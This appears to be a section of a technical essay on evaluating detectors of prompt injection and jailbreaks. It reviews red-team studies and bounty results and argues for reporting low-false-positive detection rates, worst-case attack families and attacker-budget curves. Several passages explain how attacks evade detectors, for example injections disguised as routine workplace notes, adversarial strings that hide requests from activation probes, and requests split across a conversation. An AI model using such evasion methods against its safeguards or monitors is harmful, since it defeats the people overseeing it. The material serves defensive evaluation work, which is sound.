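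Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. The only detectors in the detailed results for human attackers are Prompt Guard and Protect AI's, each tested in one scenario with six model settings. In nine of these twelve comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9% to 24% with Prompt Guard. The reason may be that different people attempted the versions with and without the detector, and that some resubmitted shorter versions of an injection that already worked, since the scoring rewarded brevity. This is more plausible than the detectors having helped the attackers.

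### Why catching these attacks raises false alarms

Many of the successful injections contained no obvious attempt to override the user. They read like routine workplace notes, for example about a procedure to complete before moving a meeting. Real documents are full of such notes, so a detector that flagged all of these injections would also flag a lot of legitimate text, as Nasr and colleagues point out.

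The limit on text detectors from the previous section also applies here, because an attacker who imitates ordinary notes shrinks the total variation distance between malicious and harmless inputs. Whether such a note is malicious often depends on information outside the text, namely who wrote it and what the user asked the agent to do. The judges in Liu's study had some of this information because they saw the user's request, but Liu did not test them against an adaptive attacker.

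Another test suggests that these detectors depend heavily on harmful-sounding wording. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested Protect AI's version 2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on one benchmark, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave nearly all the missed attacks a near-zero probability of being malicious, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught them.

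Biswas attributed the misses to detectors that relied on harmful content instead of the structure of an injection. A program without access to the detectors' internals then rewrote injections as innocuous prose, and nearly all the rewritten injections evaded detection. Some still worked when Biswas tested them against a target model. The method was most effective for the most dangerous category of attack.

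### WARD, a detector trained against an attacker

The best results against adaptive attacks come from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, which describes a detector for agents that browse the web. WARD is a small language model that reads the user's task, the page's HTML and a screenshot, and runs alongside the agent. Its developers trained it in three stages:

1. They trained it on about 177,000 examples from real websites and simulated platforms such as email and social media, roughly half of them malicious.
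2. They added attacks aimed at the detector itself, for instance text telling it that the page is safe.
3. They set a language model to attack it. The attacker had up to five tries per example, and could learn from WARD's explanations and from its own earlier successes and failures. A second model discarded injections too weak to mislead an agent. The developers then retrained WARD on the attacks that had got through, and repeated the process for three cycles.

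The third stage resembles the adversarial training that worked best for image classifiers, because the attacks change as the detector improves.

WARD's most striking result is a 0% attack success rate with two agents on the VPI benchmark. This result is static because VPI is a fixed set of 306 malicious examples that its creators made without WARD in mind. Cao and colleagues also ran two adaptive tests, and WARD did well but not perfectly in both.

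In one test, they used the attacker from the third stage on websites that WARD had not trained on, with ten tries per example. It beat the smaller version of WARD on 5.6% of examples and the larger version on 3.1%. Before the third stage, those figures were 29% and 22%, so training against the attacker helped. But the same attacker, using the same language model, had produced the training attacks. Ten tries is also a low limit. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the four other detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries for a successful attack ranged from 21 to 46, depending on the detector, so a limit of ten would have missed more than half of their successes.

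The other test used PIArena, an attack framework that uses another language model, GPT-5.1, to improve a population of injections over several generations based on the defence's feedback. On 1,700 text tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against WARD and 92% of the time against Meta's original Prompt Guard. This is better evidence because a different group designed the attack and the tasks were unlike those in WARD's training data. However, WARD's developers ran the test themselves, and PIArena was not designed to exploit WARD's particular weaknesses.

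A detector could also get a low attack success rate on unfamiliar documents by flagging most of them. WARD's false-positive rate is only about 0.3% of steps, but that figure comes from agents browsing websites, not from the PIArena tasks.

DataSentinel's history is a reason to wait for tests by outsiders. The detector prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. DataSentinel's developers also trained it against an adapting attacker and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues then gave an attacking model the methods section of the DataSentinel paper and trained that model through trial and error. The attacking model got past the detector every time while redirecting the target model to the attacker's task. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of image detectors had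 similar results.

WARD differs from DataSentinel in important ways, so DataSentinel's failure does not show that WARD would fail too. WARD has already passed the PIArena test, in which DataSentinel stopped only about half the attacks.

Cao and colleagues describe one of WARD's failures. A user wanted a list of used bicycles for sale in Berlin, and the attacker added a box of recommended results filled with invented listings to the page. The box contained no suspicious instruction and looked like a normal feature of a shopping site. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that making WARD stricter about such boxes would probably produce more false alarms on ordinary pages, the same trade-off Nasr and colleagues found with workplace notes.

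WARD's test set also shows how much a detector's ranking depends on who designed the test. WARD caught more than 99% of the attacks in that set, while BrowseSafe, an earlier detector from the group behind BrowseSafe++, caught 19%. Each group's newest detector ranks first on that group's own benchmark, and neither paper's main comparison includes the other group's newest detector.

### Unsophisticated attackers

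Most people who plant injections will not run hundreds of queries against a particular detector. Detectors have some value against these attackers, as Nasr and colleagues grant, but their figures show that the benefit varies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without a detector, 26% with Prompt Guard and 28% with Model Armor. Only PIGuard stopped it completely, but it also stopped much of the user's work.

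Newer detectors do better on this kind of attack. Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the fixed AgentDojo injections and all of those in τ-bench at a 1% false-positive rate. At its default threshold, it flagged none of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's. These results would justify using it against copied attacks if the tool outputs resemble those in the test.

Agents already resist most injections found in the wild, which succeeded on at most 4% of tasks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A separate detector may still catch some of the rest. Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. However, many of these models also flagged a large share of harmless pages.

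For more determined attackers, Liu recommends combining a detector with a system whose design prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. In one such design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it can decide what to do next.

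## Jailbreak detectors: AUC compared with testing by red teams

Unlike a prompt injection, a jailbreak comes from the user, who wants an answer the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The user sees every reply and can rewrite the prompt at will.

Academic papers on jailbreak detectors commonly report their AUC on published jailbreaks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has instead tested detectors with red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. It reported how long they worked and how much harmful information they obtained.

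### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which reflect what the prompt means as well as how it is worded. A detector that reads these internal signals may therefore recognise a harmful request in disguise. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four such detectors:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
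- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to fit a given reply, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for activity associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.

A simple perplexity check, which looks for stretches of improbable text, served as a baseline. Every detector was tested on four small open models with twelve families of published jailbreaks, none adapted to the detectors. The table gives averages over the twelve families for Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

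| Detector | AUC | Detection at a 1% false-positive budget | Detection at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17% | 74% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20% | 65% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 42% | 68% |
| Perplexity check | 0.595 | 16% | 23% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1% | 9% |

MTK had the highest AUC, but at the 1% budget the linear probe caught an average of 42% of attacks, more than twice as many as MTK. No internal detector had a higher average at that budget on any of the four models. On Llama-2, the perplexity check (AUC 0.57) caught 17% of attacks at the 1% budget, while MTK (AUC 0.94) caught 13%.

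### Scores packed just below the threshold

The averages hide near-total failures on particular attacks. SAA attacks place the harmful request in a template and add text found by automated search. The first section's example of an AUC of 0.918 with almost no detection came from SAA. At the 5% budget on Llama-3, MTK caught only one of the 500 SAA prompts.

The SAA scores cluster just below the threshold. If they were spread out like those of the invented detector in the first section, an AUC of 0.918 would correspond to 63% detection at this budget.

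On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. The test used 500 harmless prompts, so the increase in detection came with only 11 more false alarms. The invented attack that raised the AUC while reducing detection to zero relied on the same sensitivity to the threshold, but nobody had designed the SAA prompts to evade MTK.

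An operator who noticed this could accept the extra false alarms on Llama-2. But a threshold estimated from a different sample of harmless prompts could easily fall on the other side of the gap. Tehabsim and colleagues consider the Llama-2 result sensitive to this chance variation and the Llama-3 failure stable.

The released SAA prompts all contained essentially the same request, so the team built another 850 with different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3, but 97% after the team removed the added string. The string was meant to make the model comply, but it also hid the request from the detector. It looks unlike normal writing, and the perplexity check caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. But across all twelve families, that check caught an average of only 12–25% of prompts at the 5% budget, because many jailbreaks are fluent text.

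Other attacks produced similar failures. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Nine combinations still failed this way when SAA was excluded, and eight of those failed on prompts translated into Zulu.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

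To keep false positives within a budget α, a developer usually scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the level that a share α of them exceed:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

Setting a threshold on sample prompts works if the detector's future users write similar ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with a 5% limit on the share of harmless prompts flagged. They then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the limit. Because the thresholds were based on only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

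The other detectors had the same problem on at least three of the four models. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the budget. A larger calibration set would not have solved this, since thresholds based on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false alarms. Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that some of their reference prompts also came from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts looked especially harmless and the threshold ended up too low.

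A low threshold also makes detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, MTK's Dolly threshold caught 96.5% of attacks while flagging 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After the team reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the false-positive rate was 5.4% and detection fell to 57%. AUC does not depend on the chosen threshold, so it reveals neither the false positives at the first setting nor the missed attacks at the second.

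In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their detector learns what safe text looks like inside a model and flags anything unusual. One version had an AUC of 0.937 on Llama-3 but caught only 46% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false-positive rate. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text flagged 12% to 92% of two kinds of harmless text absent from the training data, depending on the language model.

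They reduced this to at most 4.1% by rescaling the scores with a labelled sample of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. An operator could collect a sample that small, but this one came from the same two sources as the test data, so a third kind of harmless text might cause the problem again.

### Reference prompts and repairs

The choice of reference prompts can matter as much as the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeatedly drew new reference prompts for MTK on Mistral, keeping the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings also gave unusually good results, with the highest average AUC out of 50 runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers do not speculate about why.

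One way to fix a missed attack is to add examples of it to the reference set. When the team replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of SAA and reduced detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%. A developer who tested only on SAA would miss the drop in detection of the other families.

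None of these failures involved an attacker who adapted to the detector. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used full access to a model's internals to reverse the rankings of internal probes in all ten configurations they attacked. An ordinary user has far less control.

### When ranking is enough

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use AUC as their main measure for probes that detect deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations. They argue that ranking is what matters in monitoring, and that no single threshold is comparable across their probes. That supports using AUC during development, but if reviewers can read only the top 1% of conversations, a better ranking of the other 99% does not help them.

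A detector with a poor detection rate at 1% false positives can still be useful if it forwards suspicious conversations to a more accurate detector instead of blocking them, because it can then tolerate a much higher false positive rate. On Llama-2, for example, MTK would have forwarded every SAA prompt at a threshold that also forwarded 7.6% of harmless prompts. Anthropic's newest system uses this two-stage design.

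Catching an attack prompt also doesn't always prevent harm, because the model may have refused anyway. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a probe for harmful requests gave a prompt 0.998 out of 1, but a probe that predicts unsafe replies gave it 0.069, and the model refused. Automatic judgements of replies can be wrong too. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

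### Paying people to break a detector

Anthropic's tests measure what attackers get out of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about which content is allowed. A language model uses it to generate training examples, and the developers add disguised and translated versions. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

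The researchers counted the defence as broken if someone found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without expert knowledge would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong. For a rough estimate, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all N steps is then 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a method that works on one question often works on the next.

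Of the 405 people invited to attack the system, 183 took an active part over two months. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A grading program compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well. Participants could usually submit a second attempt after learning which answers had passed.

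None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and no one answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the higher-scoring reports exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention the right topics, so Sharma and colleagues think the scores overstate how useful many of these answers were.

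One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier's scores alone could not have revealed this error.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the criterion because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most if a single answer is dangerous on its own. The choice of questions also affects the result. Only four reports contained answers to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest.

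### Robustness and refusals from different systems

The system that withstood the red team refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for anyone to deploy it. Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons questions. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

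The paid red team never attacked this version. Sharma and colleagues ran a static test on it with generated jailbreaks, including some designed to get past classifiers, and the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The paper's abstract reports over 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38-point increase in refusals within a few sentences of each other, but the two results come from detectors at very different operating points.

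A public challenge followed in February 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline.

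The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

### What hours of effort measure

Hours of effort are a rough estimate of how hard it is to discover a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then adjusted the total using participants' self-reported hours. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated this estimate.

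Even thousands of hours of testing without a success cannot rule out a fairly high rate of discovery. If each hour had the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in T hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. For 3,000 hours, that limit is one discovery per 1,000 hours. A team of five working full time would reach 1,000 hours in five weeks. The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with this limit.

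Some hours of testing are more productive than others, though. The 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, and many of them probably tried the same familiar ideas. One expert working for months could get further than a crowd working the same total hours. Attackers can also use software to make thousands of attempts unattended. Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search, at least until the company responds.

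The most successful attacker matters more than the average one, as in the competition against prompt-injection detectors. The total number of hours is weak evidence of how skilled that attacker was or how hard the prize made them try. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid as soon as an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

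### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from further attacks on the previous generation of classifiers. Attackers had evaded them by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The new classifier evaluates both together.

Disguising a conversation also makes the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. Like altered malware, a jailbreak has to keep working after the attacker has disguised it. The large difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

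In the final system, a linear probe on the model's activations checks every conversation and forwards about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores. The table compares this system with earlier versions. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got such answers to all eight.

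| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Universal jailbreaks found by paid participants | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost, previous generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
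| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is clear, as Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The refusal rate is also convincing, because Anthropic measured it on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and so avoided the error that Tehabsim and colleagues found in thresholds set on curated prompts. The system refused one in 2,000 requests (0.05%), a much stricter limit than the 1% at which the academic detectors missed most attacks.

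The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system had been no better than the previous generation, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The participants also attacked different underlying models, and the questions and rewards changed during the work. The rate of failures per query also falls if attackers send more hopeless attempts. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

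Results for the two-stage system without a probe depended heavily on who tested it. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but according to a footnote, experts outside the paid programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Linear probes did far better in Anthropic's static tests than in those of Tehabsim and colleagues. In the Anthropic tests, Cunningham and colleagues ran probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. An attack also failed if the model gave no harmful answer, so the probe did not necessarily catch the other 98.6%. The probe also had the advantages of targeting one category of harm, being trained on far more examples and being able to keep checking while the model wrote its answer. Tehabsim and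 colleagues' results therefore do not show that all internal probes are poor detectors.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic organised all these tests, although it recruited outsiders for many of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. Their testers found further weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, instead of fixing only that weakness.

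Britain's AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A month earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that paid participants found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's final system. An automated attack makes hours of human effort a poorer guide to security, because the method may take months to develop but little work to reuse.

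Defences have still improved. According to Computer Weekly, the AI Security Institute's testers could bypass every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between models in the effort required. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Specialists worked these hours with their own software, so they are not comparable with the thousands of hours that a crowd spends in a bounty programme.

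For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker must spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The comparison covers whole products, so it does not separate the detectors' contribution from the models' own refusals. However, it avoids one weakness of comparing bounty programmes, in which different people attack different systems for different rewards.

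## What to report alongside AUC and F1

FAR.AI's comparison measured the resources an attack requires, which neither AUC nor F1 measures. A developer can supply this and the other missing figures in seven steps. Most developers already have the data for the first four. The next two require someone to attack the detector, and the last applies to only a few kinds of input.

### Step 1: set a false-alarm budget from real traffic

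The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many inputs the detector will check and how many false alarms people can handle. A service that checks 50,000 documents a day and has staff to review 50 false alarms can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In an intrusion-detection example from Škvára and colleagues, a security officer can investigate at most k alerts a day, so the useful measure is precision among the k highest-scoring inputs.

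A conventional false-positive rate such as 5% is a poor substitute for the rate the deployment can tolerate. Škvára and colleagues ranked anomaly detectors by detection at a 5% false-positive rate and at 1%, and the average rank correlation between the two was 0.67. The AUC ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the 1% ranking, so testing at the wrong false-positive rate was hardly better than using AUC.

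The budget also has to apply to whatever a false alarm interrupts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers AI agents whose detector checks the same task several times. If each check of a harmless task has a probability p of raising an alarm, and the n checks are independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of interrupting a harmless task and the checks are independent, ten checks interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. If they are not independent, the figure for n checks with a false-positive rate of p each can be anywhere from p to n × p (up to 100%), so it can only be determined by counting interrupted tasks.

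### Step 2: freeze the threshold, then measure both error rates

The developer should set the threshold on one collection of harmless inputs, freeze it, and then measure TPR and FPR on inputs that weren't used to choose it. A threshold tuned on the test set automatically meets the FPR limit on that set, so the result is no evidence that it will meet the limit on later traffic.

Gao followed this procedure with detectors that read a language model's activations, using AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Each test case was ten attempts at one task. With a 10% false-alarm limit, two detectors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the cases that included harmless attempts. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been below 0.2%, so the harmless tasks had probably changed. Another detector had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts,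 but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which an injection had worked. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence insufficient.

A threshold set on one system also tends to work poorly on another. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) tested a detector on a language model it had not been calibrated for, using a category of attack that was also new to it. The AUC was still 0.915, but the detector caught 5.0% of attacks at the old threshold.

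### The argument from membership inference

Security researchers had long tested spam and malware detectors at low false-positive rates. In a 2022 security conference paper, Carlini and colleagues did the same for membership inference, the attack from the first section in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. In their tests, half the examples came from the training data, so a random guess would be right half the time.

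The simplest attack guesses that an example came from the training data if the model's error on it is low. On a standard image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest errors, where it was most confident. The overall accuracy overstates the threat to privacy because it includes the attack's success at recognising images that had not been in the training data.

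Attacks with similar AUCs can also perform very differently at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues tested several versions of their own attack, varying only how it transformed the model's output before scoring it. The AUCs all lay between 0.68 and 0.72, but the detection rates at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. The final version, LiRA, identified 8.4% of the training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate, although its 64% accuracy was only a few points higher than the simple attack's. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates.

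The gap can be smaller. On Škvára and colleagues' anomaly data, the detector with the highest AUC had a detection rate at 1% false positives that was, on average, only 2.4% lower than the best available. This is a reason to keep AUC in the report, although nobody was attacking those detectors.

### Step 3: check that the harmless sample is large enough

If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless inputs, the result supports a false-positive rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but no stronger claim. With a true false-positive rate of α, the chance of seeing no false alarms on n inputs is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 5% for a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 inputs. A single false alarm in the same sample raises the upper limit to about 0.16%.

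Gao uses the same arithmetic to find the smallest calibration set that can support a threshold:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, usually 5%. The formula gives 59 harmless inputs for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and almost 30,000 for 0.01%. With exactly that many, the threshold must be set at the highest harmless score in the set, and the detector may catch very little.

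In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for calibration, and even a 10% false-positive budget needs 29, so Gao set no threshold. Reporting a false-positive rate of 0% would have been misleading, because a detector without a threshold never raises an alarm.

Four studies of the text detector Pangram found no false alarms on older human writing, but the same arithmetic gives each a different upper limit on the false alarm rate because their samples differ in size. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 1% for the 306 abstracts, 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 texts, 0.15% for the Chicago study's 1,992 passages, and about 0.03% for the largest collection, which has 9,687 texts.

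Guo and colleagues set a rule that a paper may report TPR at 0.1% FPR only if it has enough harmless test inputs to measure a rate that low. Otherwise, it should state the lowest FPR its sample can measure, without smoothing the curve or extrapolating from it. They also ask for the number of false alarms per 10,000 harmless inputs and for precision at the base rate expected in use.

Large samples are hard to collect in some fields. *On Reliability of Efficient Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) notes that more observations in membership inference mean training more models. Detector operators can collect samples more easily because harmless traffic arrives every day. However, 1,000 messages built from one template are closer to one observation than to 1,000. Real traffic may also contain a few attacks, so someone should read the flagged inputs before counting them as false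 alarms.

### Step 4: report the worst attack family

An average over attack families measures performance against an attacker who picks a family at random, but real attackers can pick the one that works. Guo and colleagues collected 40 published methods of attacking language models, from jailbreaks to tampering with training data, and tested how well detectors caught each method without having been trained on it. The table gives averages over five language models, at false-positive rates between 0.5% and 0.7%.

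| Detector | AUC | Mean detection | Worst of 40 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using words and letter sequences | 0.989 | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Linear classifier using activations from every layer | 0.992 | 90.7% | 0.5% |
| MechAudit, the team's own detector | 0.993 | 81.1% | 50.4% |

The AUCs are almost equal. The word-based classifier has the highest mean detection of the three, but an attacker who knows which attack method it misses will get through every time. MechAudit's worst figure is also an average over language models, and its results vary between them. For one attack, which plants a hidden trigger during training, MechAudit caught 99% of cases on Llama-3.2-3B but none on Qwen3-4B.

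Biometrics has a precedent in ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for testing scanners against fakes such as a mask or a photograph held up to the camera. The standard sets out how to test and report, and classifies the known types of attack. According to the guide *ISO 30107*, testers must report the share of fakes that get past the scanner separately for each type, and the type with the highest share determines the overall level of security. Testers also report how many genuine users the scanner rejects. VU Security's vendor guide, *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, advises reading the two error rates together, because a stricter setting lets fewer fakes through but rejects more genuine users.

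When few attacks are tested from each family, the lowest detection rate among the families tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the attacks in every family, and a tester tries 20 attacks from each of 40 families. There is about a 73% chance that at least one family will show a detection rate of 60% or less just by chance. A report should include the number of attacks tested in the worst family, and a tester who finds a low rate in a small sample should collect more attacks from that family.

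A developer can hide a poor result on one family by merging it with a family on which the detector does better, so it is best to define the families before running the test.

### Step 5: plot attack success against the attacker's budget

The first four steps can all use attacks made without regard to the detector. The fifth needs an adaptive attack, and the result should be a curve:

success at budget b = share of attack goals achieved at least once within b

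The budget b can be the number of queries, the size of the changes, money or working time, though hours of red-teaming are a rough measure for the reasons given in the previous section. The curve never falls as b grows.

A single point on the curve of attack success against attacker budget can mislead. Two detectors might both fail against half of all attacks at 500 queries, but one could reach that level after five queries and the other after 400. An attacker limited to 20 queries would then succeed half the time against the first detector and less often against the second. Similarly, Jung and Szyller found a 91% success rate on mislabelled training images with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, but 4 levels were already enough for 61%.

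Testers should plot a second curve for the same attack with the detector switched off, since the protected system may resist some attacks by itself, as GPT-5 Mini did. They also have to state what the attacker knew, because an attacker with white-box access to the detector poses a different threat from one who sees only its verdicts.

Grading attacks by effort is already normal in biometrics. The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard sets no levels, according to VU Security, but the testing laboratory iBeta applies the standard's methods in levels based on the time, skill, equipment and cost needed to make a fake.

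### Step 6: account for repeated attempts

If a detector catches 75% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 94% chance of evading it at least once (see the first section). To hold that chance to 5%, the detector would have to catch 99.5% of single attempts, or 99.95% if the attacker makes 100.

Attempts by one attacker are rarely independent, so a tester should measure success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts directly instead of calculating the later figures from the first. If a detector always misses the same quarter of attacks and always catches the rest, its detection rate is 75%, but sending an attack ten times succeeds no more often than sending it once. Success can also rise faster than independent attempts would predict, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next.

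Banning accounts limits how many attempts an attacker can make with each one. If an operator closes an account after three flagged attempts, an attacker facing 75% detection has a 58% chance of getting something through before losing the account, assuming independence. Using four accounts raises that chance to 97%. Because attackers need new accounts to keep trying, bans deter them if accounts require a payment or an identity check, but do little if they require neither.

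Bans also affect honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless inputs has about an 8% chance of triggering three or more false alarms. Some attackers can't be banned because they work offline, where the defender never sees their failed attempts. For example, a forger can test images on a private copy of the detector, and a malware author can edit a file until it passes.

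### Step 7: state any certified guarantee

An attack searches for failures, while a certificate rules them out. For a particular input x and a limit ε, it guarantees that

f(x + change) = f(x) for every change of size ε or less

where f is the detector's decision. The share of attacks that the detector flags with such a guarantee is a lower limit on detection under attack, for changes of that size. The best known attack provides an upper limit, and the true worst case lies between them.

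Certificates exist mainly for image classifiers, and for malware detectors when the attacker can change only a limited part of a file. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. A clear majority guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that small changes to the input cannot alter the outcome. Another method calculates the range of values each part of a neural network could take under any permitted change.

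Randomised smoothing and calculated ranges can both reduce ordinary accuracy. In Jung and Szyller's experiments on CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with standard adversarial training and no guarantee classified 84% of unaltered images correctly. The figure was 74% with randomised smoothing and 36% with calculated ranges. Among the malware detectors in the section on malware and fraud, one smoothed variant had an F1 of only 0.67.

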